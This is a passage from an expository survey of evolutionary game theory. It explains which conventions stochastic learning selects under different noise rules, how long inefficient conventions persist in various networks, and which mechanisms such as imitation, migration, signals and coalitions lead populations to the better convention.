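The best-known model of this kind is older than the objection. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, studied populations that follow logit choice, a rule under which the odds of choosing one action over another depend on how much more it pays:

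log (probability of A / probability of B) = (payoff of A − payoff of B) / *T*.

When the temperature *T* is high, agents choose almost at random, and when it is close to zero they almost always choose the best response. At low temperatures, the probability of a mistake that lowers an agent's payoff by *d* is about *e*^(−*d*/*T*), so mistakes with larger losses are exponentially rarer.

When a share *x* of the population plays A in the running example, the average payoff of A minus that of B is 3*x* − 2. The first agent to leave all-B gives up 2. An agent who switches when a third of the others already play A gives up only 1, and one who switches right at the threshold gives up nothing. If each of these agents errs independently, their probabilities multiply and the losses in the exponents add up. The escape cost is thus the total of the losses along the way, which in a large population is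 *N* times an integral:

From all-B: ∫ (2 − 3*x*) d*x*, for *x* from 0 to 2/3, which is 2/3.

From all-A: ∫ (3*x* − 2) d*x*, for *x* from 2/3 to 1, which is 1/6.

The resistance to leaving each convention, per agent, is the area of a triangle. The triangle for all-B is two thirds wide and 2 high, so its area is 2/3. The triangle for all-A is one third wide and 1 high, so its area is 1/6. The risk-dominant convention, all-B, is therefore still selected. Its resistance is now four times that of all-A, whereas it was only twice as large when we counted mistakes.

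The odds of finding everyone at A rather than at B are about *e*^(−*N*/(2*T*)). This formula is exact for ten agents who each respond to the other nine. At a temperature of 0.5, these agents err about 12 percent of the time when everyone is at A and 2 percent of the time when everyone is at B, and the odds are 1 to 22,000.

Other rules give different costs. Under probit choice, agents misjudge each payoff by a normally distributed amount, and large errors of judgement are so rare that the cost of a mistake grows with the square of the loss. Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, treats all three rules in one framework. Applied to the running example, his method gives these escape costs per agent (only the comparison within a row means anything, because each rule measures noise in its own units):

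| Rule | Cost of a mistake that loses *d* | Escape from all-A | Escape from all-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equally likely mistakes** | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Logit** | *d* | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| **Probit** | *d*²/4 | 1/36 | 2/9 |

All-B is selected in every row. When agents meet in random pairs, the payoff difference is linear in *x*, so agents lose more by deviating from the convention with the wider basin. Any rule under which mistakes that lose agents more payoff are never more likely must therefore favor that convention. Sandholm also found the same result whether the noise vanishes first or the population grows first, which matters because real agents' mistakes aren't vanishingly rare.

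Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, observed that these rules all treat the two actions alike. The odds of choosing A when its payoff is higher by 1 are the same as the odds of choosing B when its payoff is higher by 1. Blume proved that this symmetry is enough for the risk-dominant convention to prevail in a large population and, conversely, that any rule without it selects the other convention in some coordination game. The error rates in Bergin and Lipman's example lack this symmetry because they depend on which action is currently best and not on how much a mistake lowers an agent's payoff.

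This settles a good deal for random pairs, but many payoffs arise in other ways. Blume mentions joining a network, whose value can depend on its membership in any number of ways. In a simple example from Sandholm, A pays 1 less than B until two thirds of the population play A, and *k* more from then on. If all mistakes are equally likely, all-B prevails however large *k* is. Under logit, the escape costs are *k*/3 from all-A and 2/3 from all-B, so all-A prevails once *k* exceeds 2. Under probit, it prevails once *k* exceeds √2, about 1.41. If *k* is 1.7, all-B prevails under logit and all-A under probit, so predicting the result requires knowing how agents misjudge the payoffs as well as the payoffs themselves. Sandholm's condition for B to be safe under every rule of this kind is that, for each size of advantage, B has an advantage at least that large over at least as wide a range of population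 mixes as A does.

### Learners who are often wrong

In all these models agents nearly always choose the best response. Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, instead studied agents whose ordinary learning is unreliable. From time to time an agent compares her recent average payoff, plus a random shock, with a fixed aspiration level. If the total is lower, she copies the action of a randomly chosen member of the population. Very rarely, she copies wrongly and takes up the other action.

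When everyone plays B, nobody can copy A, so one copying error has to introduce it. No further errors are necessary after that, because B-players who have bad luck may drop B and copy the A-player. A usually dies out again, because A-players do worse and give up sooner, but a long enough run of luck will carry A past the threshold. In an example from Binmore and Samuelson, 33 of 100 agents must switch and copying errors have a probability of 1 in 1,000. The expected wait is about 300,000 periods, compared with 1.7 × 10⁷² when the population can leave only by simultaneous mistakes.

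Their model can also select a different convention. Selection depends on the ratio between the rates at which A-players and B-players give up their actions at each population mix. In a large population, the action that prevails is the one with the lower average logarithm of this rate, taken over all mixes from no A-players to all A-players.

Suppose, in the running example, that the chance of giving up an action is proportional to how far its average payoff falls short of 4.01. Near all-B, A-players give up about twice as often as B-players. Near all-A, B-players give up about a hundred times as often as A-players, whose average payoff is only slightly below 4.01. The first steps away from all-A are therefore very unlikely, which nearly makes up for its smaller basin, so all-B prevails only narrowly. If a B-player who meets an A-player gets 2.9 instead of 3, all-A prevails, although the threshold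 is still about 65 percent and all-B is still risk-dominant. But if agents aspire to 4.1 instead of 4.01, all-B prevails again.

So the level of payoffs matters a great deal for agents who stop searching when they are satisfied, although it had no influence on the switching threshold. This gives some support to Bergin and Lipman's suggestion that agents at a good convention experiment less. But the support is fragile because it depends on an aspiration level that can't be determined from the payoffs. Binmore and Samuelson also let learning rules compete with each other, and found that the surviving rules select the risk-dominant convention under some conditions but not others.

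### Deviating on purpose

In the marriage example, female ownership of property ended with the fewest mistakes when four women proposed male ownership, against their own interest. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, considered this historically implausible. People who refuse the customary terms, such as workers who strike or employers who lock them out, usually want better terms for themselves. In their model, an agent who deviates proposes only arrangements that she would gain from if everyone adopted them.

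This changes who starts a transition and how many people it takes. Under female ownership the deviators are now men, and women will give up their payoff of 5 for the 3 they get from joint ownership only once five eighths of the men (15 of 24) propose it. Leaving joint ownership takes 18 deviators of one sex, because the other sex must accept a drop from 3 to 1. Joint ownership still has the tree with the fewest mistakes, 30 against 33 for either kind of sole ownership, but every transition now requires a majority of one sex to deviate.

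In other games, replacing random mistakes with intentional deviations changes which convention is selected. Naidu and colleagues give an example with three possible contracts, worth (5, 60), (12, 20) and (36, 1) to the two sides, who get nothing if they disagree. Random mistakes select the middle contract, known as the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargain, which gives each side one third of the most it could get. Intentional deviations select the first contract, known as the Nash bargain, which has the largest product of payoffs (300, against 240 and 36).

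The running example has no conflict of interest, since everyone prefers all-A. If deviations were always intentional, agents at all-B would sometimes try A, but agents at all-A would never try B, so the population would eventually reach all-A and never leave. This is the most extreme form of Bergin and Lipman's reversal, and here agents' preferences explain why the error rates differ. But if agents at all-A occasionally play B, out of confusion or inexperience, then in a large population the reversal holds only if those mistakes are rarer than the square of the error rate at all-B, as before.

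Purposeful deviation does not always improve things. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, allow deviations to be intentional to any degree and let the two groups differ in size. Suppose an unequal contract gives each rich agent 4 and each poor agent 1, while an equal contract gives 3 to both. The equal contract has the larger total and is risk-dominant. With fully intentional deviations, the rich concede once four sevenths of the poor hold out for equality, and the poor concede once three quarters of the rich hold out for inequality. If there are 20 poor agents and 10 rich ones, it takes 12 poor agents to upset the unequal convention but only 8 rich agents to upset the equal one. Their greater number puts the poor at a disadvantage, because a large group is less likely than a small one to have most of its members deviate at the same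 moment by chance.

One can also combine the two ideas, so that deviations are rarer when they cost more and also lean toward what the deviator wants. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* works out which bargain prevails in each case:

| | Deviations in any direction | Deviations only toward a preferred contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of deviating ignored** | Equal fractions of each side's maximum (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | Largest product of payoffs (Nash) |
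| **Logit choice** | A new solution, the "Logit bargaining solution" | Equal payoffs (Egalitarian) |

The four models share the same payoffs and best responses, and differ only in how agents deviate from those responses. The experiments reported alongside the theory suggest that people's deviations are intentional and depend on payoffs, which would match the model in the bottom right corner.

### When agents follow different rules

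Real populations probably contain some people who respond to payoffs, some who make mistakes at random and some who copy others. Newton (2019), in *Conventions under Heterogeneous Choice Rules*, found a condition that one can check for each agent separately. It compares two situations where everyone who plays A in the first plays B in the second. An agent's rule leans toward B if, as noise vanishes, she is never more likely to switch from B to A in the first situation than from A to B in the second.

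The simplest comparison in the running example is between all-B and all-A. An agent loses 2 in payoff by switching to A at all-B, and 1 by switching to B at all-A. The two mistakes are equally likely if she ignores these losses, but the first is less likely if she follows logit choice. Both rules satisfy the condition for this pair of situations and for every other pair.

Marcin Pęski had already proved that a convention is stochastically stable if the population's behaviour as a whole leans toward it in this sense. Newton showed that the population's behaviour has this property if each agent's rule does. This holds even if agents follow different rules, if one agent alternates between rules, and if agents revise at different times or independently at the same time. A population in which half the agents follow logit choice and half make equally likely mistakes will therefore still select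 all-B, and we can show this without counting mistakes or drawing trees.

The condition also shows where the guarantee does not apply. An earlier draft, *Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018), covers several families of rules. For agents who look only at their own gains and losses, risk dominance is enough, regardless of who interacts with whom. For several kinds of imitator, Newton's result requires an action whose payoff is at least as high as the other's when players match and also when they mismatch. Neither action in the running example meets this requirement, because A does better when players match (4 against 2) and B does better when they mismatch (3 against 0). Newton's theorem therefore does not determine which convention such imitators select, which is consistent with the near tie in Binmore and Samuelson's model.

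The guarantee also doesn't cover agents who care about their partners' payoffs. Playing A instead of B raises the partner's payoff from 0 to 4 if the partner plays A and from 2 to 3 if the partner plays B. If everyone acted to maximize the sum of both payoffs, a pair of A-players would be worth 8, a pair of B-players 4 and a mismatched pair 3. The switching threshold would fall from two thirds to one sixth, and all-A would then be favored under the same theorem.

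### What one has to measure

To predict the long-run odds of each convention, we need to know how often agents choose A at every population mix, not just how often they err at the two conventions. A population moving from one convention to the other passes through all the mixes in between, and under logit choice, mistakes are much more likely near the threshold than at the start. An experimenter could measure these choice frequencies for people or language models by showing them different mixes and recording their choices. If agents revise one at a time and independently, and respond only to the current mix, the frequencies determine the long-run odds without any further assumption about why mistakes happen.

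Small differences in the curve can decide the result. Suppose 100 agents play the running game and err 10 percent of the time when B is the best response. They will spend nearly all their time near all-B if they err 2 percent of the time when A is the best response, but near all-A if that rate is 0.5 percent. An experiment would need several hundred observations in A's basin to tell those two error rates apart with any confidence.

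We can't apply an error-rate curve measured in one game to another unless we know what produces it. To find out, we have to vary the loss from a mistake while holding the agents' current payoff fixed, then do the reverse, and see which changes the error rate. We also have to check whether, for the same loss, agents deviate more readily toward the convention they prefer, and whether they respond to payoffs at all or copy others. In the models, mistakes are also independent across agents. If agents make the same mistake at the same time because they share a source of information or a way of reasoning, multiplying their separate error rates will make an escape from a convention look far less likely than it is.

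## How long does an inefficient convention last?

In a large population where everyone interacts with everyone, a convention that agents follow almost none of the time in the long run can still last longer than any period we care about. The population can abandon it much sooner when agents respond only to their neighbours or make mistakes fairly often. But it is the risk-dominant action that then spreads quickly, and in the running example that action is the worse one.

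### What population size does to the wait

When the ten agents playing the running example all revise in every period with an error rate of 0.1, they leave all-A about once in 78 periods and all-B about once in 110,000. If a period is a day, the first wait is under three months and the second is about 300 years.

The same binomial calculation gives these waits for larger populations:

| Agents | Mistakes needed to leave all-A | Expected wait at all-A | Mistakes needed to leave all-B | Expected wait at all-B |
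|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 78 | 7 | 110,000 |
| 20 | 7 | 420 | 14 | 4.6 billion |
| 50 | 17 | 260,000 | 34 | 10²² |
| 100 | 34 | 14 billion | 67 | 10⁴² |
| 200 | 67 | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | 134 | 10⁸³ |

The waits grow exponentially with the number of agents. In a large population, each additional agent lengthens the wait at all-A by about 22 percent on average and multiplies the wait at all-B by about 2.5. The waits grow because an escape always requires the same fraction of the population to err in the same period, and in a larger population the fraction who err in any one period is less likely to be far from 10 percent.

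In the long run, a population of 100 agents spends only about one part in 10³² of its time at all-A, so all-A is very far from being stochastically stable. But a population that starts there will stay for 14 billion periods on average, or 39 million years if a period is a day. Its starting point is therefore a much better guide to what it will do than the long-run distribution.

In the running example, this delay keeps the population at the better convention. In the friendly game, where matching on A gives 2 and matching on B gives 1, it keeps the population at B, the worse one, until more than a third of the agents switch to A. Sandholm calculated the expected wait for 200 agents with an error rate of 0.1. It is 6.6 × 10¹⁸ periods, the same as in the last row of the table, because this escape also takes 67 mistakes. Even if each period lasted only a second, that would be about 200 billion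 years.

Spreading the mistakes over time doesn't shorten the wait much. If agents revise one at a time, a mistake lasts until the agent who made it revises again. Mistakes can therefore accumulate, but agents also keep correcting them. Near all-A, the number of B-players at any moment has the same binomial distribution as before, so the wait grows at the same exponential rate.

A growing population might never leave its first convention. Sandholm describes work with Ady Pauzner showing that even extremely slow growth has this effect when mistakes are rare enough. Each newcomer lowers the chance of escape, and if that chance falls fast enough, its sum over all future periods is very small. Suppose the 100 agents at all-A gain one member every thousand periods, and newcomers start with the existing convention. The probability that this population ever tips to all-B is less than one in a million.

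These waits come from one simple learning rule, but waits also grow exponentially under many others. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, studied populations in which one agent revises at a time and the probability of each choice varies smoothly with the current mix of actions. This covers logit choice and several kinds of imitation. They kept the agents' behaviour fixed, mistakes included, and let the population grow. A large population then almost certainly stays close to the path it would follow on average. If 60 percent of agents play A at the start and there is little noise, the population moves close to all-B and stays there for a time that grows at least exponentially with the number of agents.

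Physicists call this metastability. The population will eventually leave the convention, but the expected wait goes to infinity as the population grows. This result applies only if the average path has a resting point near the convention, and there may be none if agents are noisy enough.

### Neighbours on a ring

In the calculations so far, every agent responds to the whole population. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that the wait could be short when agents respond only to those near them.

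Suppose 100 agents stand in a circle and each plays the running example with her two neighbours. If one neighbour plays A and the other plays B, the share playing A is one half, which is below the two-thirds threshold, so the agent's best response is B. One neighbour playing B is therefore enough to make an agent play B.

Suppose all agents play A and two adjacent ones switch to B by mistake. In the next period, each still has a neighbour playing B, so both stay with B, and the agents on either side of the pair join them. Without further mistakes, the block of B players grows by two agents each period and covers the whole circle after 49 periods. With an error rate of 0.1, the chance that some adjacent pair errs in a given period is about 60 percent. The first such pair should therefore appear within about two periods, compared with a wait of 14 billion periods when the same 100 agents all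 respond to each other.

The time until most agents play B is about the same in a ring of a million agents as in a smaller ring, because groups of neighbors playing B form in many places at once and spread in parallel.

Leaving all-B is harder, because B spreads back as long as two adjacent B-players remain. Sandholm notes that at least half the population must switch at once to disturb the risk-dominant convention. With 100 agents and an error rate of 0.1, the expected wait for 50 simultaneous mistakes is more than 10²³ periods.

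The neighbourhoods don't have to be tiny, either. If each agent plays with the ten nearest agents on either side, eight adjacent mistakes are enough to start the spread. The agent at the end of this block sees seven B-players among her 20 neighbours, so 65 percent play A, which is just below the threshold. Eight simultaneous mistakes in one place are rare, but the number needed is the same for a ring of a hundred agents and a ring of a million.

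Local interaction therefore makes it plausible that the theory's prediction will come true within a reasonable time. In the running example, a large population that would have kept the better convention for millions of years loses it in a few dozen periods if its members look only at their neighbours. In the friendly game, a player needs only one neighbour taking the better action to switch to it, so the same process moves the population out of the inefficient convention.

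### Change in small steps

A block of B-players grows through best responses alone on the ring, but not on a square grid, where each agent has four neighbours. In the running example, an agent on the grid plays B if at least two of its neighbours do. A rectangle of B-players can persist, since even the agents at its corners have two B-playing neighbours. But an agent just outside one of its sides has only one, so the rectangle doesn't grow.

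A single mistake can change this. If an agent just outside the rectangle switches to B, the next agent along that side has two B-playing neighbours, the one who made the mistake and one inside the rectangle. If she revises before the mistake is corrected, she switches too, and the rest of the row can follow. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, point out that physicists had long studied this process as nucleation. Mistakes can also shrink a block, but under some technical conditions growth outpaces shrinkage once the block passes a certain size, which doesn't depend on the size of the grid.

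The rectangles show that change can be fast even when it takes many mistakes, because the wait depends on how many of them have to come close together. Suppose that moving from one convention to another takes six simultaneous mistakes. With an error rate of 0.01, the wait is on the order of 10¹² periods. If there is a third convention in between, which takes three mistakes to reach and three more to leave in either direction, each step takes on the order of a million periods. The population may slip back a few times before it gets across, but that only multiplies the wait by a small number.

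Ellison's 2000 article accounts for intermediate resting points with a measure called the modified coradius. The value of a route to a convention is the number of mistakes along it minus the radius of every intermediate resting point, where the radius is the fewest mistakes needed to leave that point's basin. Each starting point has a smallest value among its routes, and the modified coradius is the largest of these across starting points. It can replace the ordinary coradius in Ellison's test for stochastic stability. According to Norman's (2003) restatement of the theorem in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, the expected wait to reach a convention that passes the test grows no faster than 1/ε raised to the power of its modified coradius.

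On a grid of 100 by 100 agents, for example, two mistaken B-players who touch diagonally can lead the two agents between them to switch to B, forming a two-by-two square. Getting from there to all-B takes up to 196 more mistakes, one for each new row or column. A route that needs all 196 takes 198 mistakes in total and passes through 196 rectangles, each with a radius of 1. Subtracting these radii from 198 leaves 2, so as mistakes become rarer, the wait along this route grows like 1/ε² rather than 1/ε¹⁹⁸.

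Norman studied the case where error rates depend on the state of the population. He found that the most likely route still passes through an intermediate resting point whenever the chance of the first step times the chance of the second is greater than the chance of a direct jump.

Intermediate resting points speed up change only in the direction they lead. The rectangles on the grid are steps toward B. A fully mixed population playing the running example has no resting points that could serve as steps from all-B to all-A, so switching to A requires two thirds of the agents to play A at the same time.

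### Which networks are slow

Ellison compared a ring with a population in which everyone meets everyone. Agents on a ring have few neighbours and share many of them with the agents next to them. Montanari and Saberi separated the effects of these two features and found that the number of neighbours doesn't determine how quickly a population leaves an inefficient convention.

In this model, agents revise one at a time by logit choice, and the question is how long the risk-dominant action takes to spread to everyone as the noise goes to zero. When a group has already adopted it, the resistance to reaching that state is the number of links between the group and everyone else, minus an amount for each member that grows with the strength of risk dominance. In the running example, that amount is a third of the member's links. Any route from one convention to the other passes through a sequence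 of such groups, and the wait is exponential in the highest resistance along the route where that maximum is lowest.

On the grid, a three-by-three square of B-players has twelve links to the outside. Its nine members have four links each, which gives a total bonus of twelve, so the cost has already fallen to zero. Larger squares have a negative cost because the number of members grows faster than the boundary. The hardest part of the route is therefore at the beginning, regardless of the grid's size.

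Now give every agent four neighbours chosen at random from the whole population. A group's outside links then grow roughly in proportion to its size, because its members' neighbours mostly don't know each other. The cost keeps rising until a sizeable fraction of the population has switched, and the wait is exponential in the number of agents. Provided that risk dominance isn't too strong, Montanari and Saberi proved the following for networks of *n* agents:

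| Network | Highest cost on the easiest route |
|---|---|
| **Ring, grid or other network with only short links** | Stays below a fixed limit |
| **Grid with added random links, long ones rare** | At least of order log *n* / log log *n* |
| **Grid with added random links, long ones common** | At least proportional to *n* |
| **Random network, same number of links for everyone** | At least proportional to *n* |

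In the second kind of network, the action spreads much as it does on the grid, but small, tightly connected regions delay the final stage. Montanari and Saberi also proved that the action spreads slowly when mistakes are equally likely, on networks where every group up to a certain size has enough neighbours outside it.

A new convention spreads slowly through a well-connected network, where a disease would spread fastest. One infected contact can be enough to pass on a disease, but an agent in a coordination game switches only after enough of her neighbours have. Long links scatter the early adopters among people who mostly still play the other action.

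These results are of limited use for estimating actual waiting times. As the noise goes to zero, even a single agent surrounded by A-players takes an extremely long time to try B. We can compare how the wait grows with the population in different networks, but even the "fast" networks can be very slow in absolute terms.

### How much noise is enough

Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, asked whether the noise has to be close to zero. They found a critical noise level for large, fully mixed populations of agents who follow logit choice. The wait grows exponentially with the number of agents when noise is below this level, but stays under a fixed limit for any number of agents when noise is above it.

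In the running example, an agent who switches to B when everyone else plays A loses 1. Suppose the temperature is set so that she switches anyway 5 percent of the time. Soon about 5 percent of the population plays B. This reduces the loss from playing B, so agents who revise now choose it 7.6 percent of the time. They choose it about 13 percent of the time when 12 percent play B, and 24 percent of the time when 20 percent do. At every mix on the way to a B majority, agents take up B slightly faster than they give it up, so there is no resting point near all-A. By Kreindler and Young's equation for the average path, a large population goes from all-A to a majority playing B after about 13 revisions per agent.

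If agents err only 1 percent of the time when everyone plays A, the share playing B settles at about 1.2 percent and the population is stuck near all-A. With a thousand agents, the expected wait before it leaves is more than 10⁷⁰ periods. The population no longer gets stuck once this error rate rises above about 4.3 percent.

More generally, let α be the relative advantage of the risk-dominant action: the loss from leaving its convention minus the loss from leaving the other one, divided by the latter. In the running example, α is (2 − 1)/1 = 1. If β is the loss from leaving the other convention divided by the temperature, agents there err with probability 1/(1 + *e*^β). Kreindler and Young proved that the spread is fast whenever β is at most 2, which is an error rate of at least about 12 percent, no matter how small α is. For larger β it is fast if

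α > (*e*^(β−1) + 4 − *e*)/β − 2.

In a large population, fixed differences between individuals in how much they like each action have the same effect as noise from mistakes, if those differences follow the right distribution.

How long an inefficient convention lasts depends on both the error rate at the convention and how that rate changes as others deviate. Suppose agents err 10 percent of the time when everyone plays A. If all mistakes are equally likely, they still err 10 percent of the time when a quarter of the population plays B, and a population of 100 stays near all-A for about 14 billion periods. Under logit choice, the chance of choosing B has risen to 37 percent at that point, and most of a large population plays B after about four revisions per agent.

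Small samples can have a similar effect. Kreindler and Young recount Sandholm's earlier result about agents who best-respond to a few randomly sampled others. In the running example, an agent who looks at two others will play B if either of them does. When B is rare, a random sample of two is nearly twice as likely to contain a B-player as a sample of one, so B keeps growing. If B starts at 1 percent of a large population, it reaches half after fewer than five revisions per agent.

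Networks complicate the argument because a population can get stuck in a vast number of mixed patterns. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, found a bound that holds for every network in which each agent has at least one neighbour. It requires that agents follow logit choice, that the error rate at the old convention is at least 5 percent, and that α is greater than 0.83. Under these conditions, the expected time until the risk-dominant action reaches half the population, counting agents with more neighbours more heavily, stays below a limit that does not depend on the network's size or shape. The running example meets these conditions at an error rate of 5 percent, and the bound is then about 76 revisions per agent if everyone has the same number of neighbours. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* extends this kind of bound to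 networks with one-way influence and to several competing innovations.

At realistic noise levels, a sufficiently strong risk-dominant action spreads quickly through networks of any shape, although the shape still affects the speed. This is consistent with the finding that random networks are slow, because that finding concerns noise close to zero.

Kreindler and Young call the risk-dominant action "the innovation" and the other one "the status quo", and they illustrate their bound with a new communication technology that is twice as good as the old one. If people reconsider once a week and initially err one time in ten, the technology will be widely adopted in less than seven months, whatever the network. This is the friendly game, where switching raises each agent's earnings from 1 to 2. But the calculation uses only α and the error rate, and α is also 1 in the running example. Under the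 same assumptions, B therefore spreads widely there in less than seven months too, although agents earn 4 each when everyone plays A and only 2 when everyone plays B.

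## What leads learners to the better convention?

In the standard models, a few A-players among many B-players earn close to nothing on average, so agents stay with B. Learners can still reach the better convention if A-players meet each other more often than they would by chance, or if learners give extra weight to A's payoff when it works. Several changes to the standard models have one of these effects, but each fails under some ordinary conditions.

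### Copying what paid most

An agent who chooses a best response compares what each action would earn against the current population, while an agent who imitates compares what each action actually earned. These earnings can differ a lot when agents play only a few games before they revise their actions. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching*, studied agents who meet one random partner per period and then move towards the action whose players earned more on average.

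Suppose 100 agents play B and two of them switch to A by mistake. They will probably meet B-players, earn 0 and switch back. But there is a 1 in 99 chance that they meet each other, and then both earn 4 while everyone else earns 2, so the others copy them. Best responders would not copy them, because an A-player's next partner will almost certainly be a B-player.

Leaving all-A takes more mistakes than leaving all-B. B-players earn at most 3 each, and only if they all meet A-players. Even then, the average for A-players doesn't fall below 3 until more than a fifth of the population plays B. With 100 agents, it therefore takes 21 mistakes to leave all-A and two to leave all-B, so all-A is stochastically stable.

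Robson and Vega-Redondo also found that convergence is relatively fast. If all 100 agents revise in every period with an error rate of 0.01, they leave all-B about once every 270 periods. Best responders would need 67 simultaneous mistakes to leave it.

Copying alone does not lead learners to the better convention. If imitators observe each action's average payoff over many meetings, chance differences average out and they switch at the same two-thirds threshold as best responders. Miękisz's *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* shows that population size matters too. In a group of four at all-A, a single agent who switches to B earns 3, while the other three average 2.67 because one of them met the B-player. One mistake is then enough to leave all-A, but leaving all-B still takes two, so all-B prevails. If a B-player got 3.9 from an A-player instead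 of 3, the same would be true of populations of up to 40.

Miękisz proved that large populations also end up at all-B when agents revise one at a time and the error rate is small but fixed. A lucky meeting then changes only one agent's action, so reaching all-A takes a long run of luck. If 100 of 1,000 agents play A, about 90 of them will normally meet B-players, and A earns more on average only if fewer than half of them do. Such deviations from the average become rarer as the population grows. If everyone revises at once, however, one lucky round can move the whole population to all-A, and Miękisz found that the efficient convention then prevails in large populations as well.

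Whether imitation leads learners to the better convention depends on details unrelated to the payoffs, such as how many games agents play between revisions and how many of them revise together. Similarly, in Binmore and Samuelson's model, a small change in imitators' aspirations could lead them to either convention.

### Moving to a better place

On Ellison's ring, the safer action spreads because agents can't choose their neighbours. Oechssler (1993), in *Competition Among Conventions*, lets them choose. The population lives in several "towns", each starting with its own convention, and agents meet only people from their own town. Agents make no mistakes, and from time to time an agent can pick a new town and a new action.

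In the running example, an agent in the B-town earns 2 and could earn 4 by moving to the A-town and playing A there. Everyone who gets the chance moves, and nobody in the A-town gains by playing B, so the B-town empties. The two-thirds threshold doesn't prevent this because nobody has to play A among B-players. Oechssler's real-world example is free trade in Europe, where country after country left protectionism to join a group whose members traded mostly with each other.

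This argument needs an A-town to exist already. If every town starts at all-B and nobody makes mistakes, nothing changes. The residents of the A-town must also deal mostly with each other. Suppose that an agent meets someone from her own town with probability δ and otherwise meets a random member of the whole population. If the two towns start with equal populations, a resident of the A-town meets an A-player with probability

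δ + ½(1 − δ).

This is more than two thirds only if δ is above one third. If the A-town holds only a tenth of the population, δ has to be above 0.63. If δ is lower, meaning there is more outside contact, the residents of the A-town would do better to play B, and the good convention would disappear.

Ely's *Local Conventions* adds mistakes, which allow a better convention to start where none existed. A few mistakes are enough to switch a nearly empty place to the better convention, A, and its higher payoffs then attract everyone else. Ely found that only efficient actions survive when agents choose their place and action together. If agents can change their action more often than their place, they still play the efficient action a positive share of the time, even as moves become very rare.

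The result changes when places can fill up. Anwar (2002) studied this case with two islands in *On the Co-existence of Conventions*. Suppose 200 agents live on them, each island holds at most 150, and everyone plays B. Agents don't mind where they live as long as both islands give the same payoff, so their numbers drift, and sometimes one island has only 50 residents. When that happens, 34 mistakes are enough to establish A there. The island then fills up to 150, after which bringing back B takes 50 mistakes.

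The 50 agents left on the other island would like to move, but there is no room. They could switch to A where they are, but that would again take 34 mistakes, and if both islands played A, the one with fewer residents might switch back after only 17. So in the long run, 150 agents earn 4 and 50 earn 2.

If each island holds only 120, neither ever has fewer than 80 residents. Establishing A then takes at least 54 mistakes and upsetting it takes 40, so both islands end up at B. In the running example, the outcome changes at a capacity of four thirds of the average population, or about 133. Residents who refuse to move have the same effect as a capacity limit, because they keep the other island from filling up.

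The island with less room can end up better off. In Anwar's model, if one island holds 120 and the other 160, the smaller one plays A because it can shrink to 40 residents, while the larger one never has fewer than 80 and is much harder to convert. This gives each island a reason to restrict entry, but if both do so strictly enough, both end up at B. Shi (2011), in *Social Planners and Local Conventions*, considered planners who set these limits for their own locations. Planners who care about the size of their population as well as its efficiency stop all movement, and the risk-dominant convention then prevails everywhere.

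### Signals and agreements

Agents who can't move away from the B-players may still be able to recognise each other. Arthur Robson suggested in 1990 that a signal could work as a "secret handshake". Suppose everyone plays B and a few newcomers send a signal that nobody else uses. They play A with anyone else who sends it and B with everyone else. They earn 4 when they meet each other and 2 otherwise, so however rare they are, they earn more on average than the B-players.

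The handshake works once only A-players use the signal, because an agent who sends it and then plays B gets 3 from them instead of the 4 she would get by playing A. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the game, where two A-players get only 2.5 each, she would gain by sending the signal and playing B, so the handshake wouldn't last. The signal doesn't work as a promise, because even a B-player earns more if her partner plays A, and so she would like her partner to expect A from her whatever she plans to do.

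But some B-players may already be sending the signal. Oechssler points out that sending it doesn't lower their payoffs, so they have no reason to stop, and it may take many simultaneous mistakes to eliminate them. If they make up more than a third of those who send the signal, B becomes the better action towards anyone who sends it. The handshake can therefore start only with a signal that is unused or nearly unused. Yong-Gwan Kim and Joel Sobel, who developed the theory of talk before play in the 1990s, relied on drift to provide one. As long as signals don't affect what people do, their use can change at random until one falls out of use.

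Two agents can also agree to switch. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (Newton 2008) adds such agreements to Young's model of adaptive play. Occasionally a group of players changes actions together, provided that none of them loses by it. When everyone plays B, two players who switch to A together each raise their payoff from 2 to 4. If such joint switches are incomparably more likely than individual mistakes, the better convention always prevails in a game with two players and two actions. Risk dominance then matters only when neither convention is better for both players.

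Joint switches must be more common than individual mistakes to change the long-run outcome. Let an individual mistake have probability ε and a joint switch probability ε^λ, so that a smaller λ makes joint switches more common. If players judge by ten remembered cases, the seven joint switches that upset all-B have a combined probability of about ε^(7λ), compared with ε⁴ for the four mistakes that upset all-A. With large samples, Newton's condition for all-A to prevail in the running example is that λ is at most one half. If individuals err once in a hundred periods, pairs must therefore agree to switch about once in ten.

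A pair gains by switching only because its members play each other. If a thousand agents all play B and meet at random, a coalition that switches to A needs more than 500 members before they earn more than their previous payoff of 2, and more than two thirds of the population before each member would want to stay with A. Newton accepts that the case for joint switching is strongest in small populations whose members can tell each other what worked. In that setting, joint switching also shortens the time it takes to reach the better convention, since a pair that has done well has good reason to do the same again.

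Small coalitions can also destroy a good convention. In one of Newton's examples, three players get 4 each at the best outcome, but two of them can switch together and get 5 each, which leaves the third with nothing. The third player's best response then brings all three down to 3 each. From there, neither a single player nor a pair can gain by switching, so all three would have to agree to go back. If larger agreements are much rarer than smaller ones, the players spend nearly all their time at the worse outcome.

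Without an agreement, even clever agents may not find the better convention. In *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, Nax and Newton (2021) let agents differ in how many steps ahead they reason about each other. Depth of reasoning had a large effect on behaviour in the short run, but a generalised form of risk dominance determined the long-run outcome, however well or badly the agents reasoned.

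### A taste for risk

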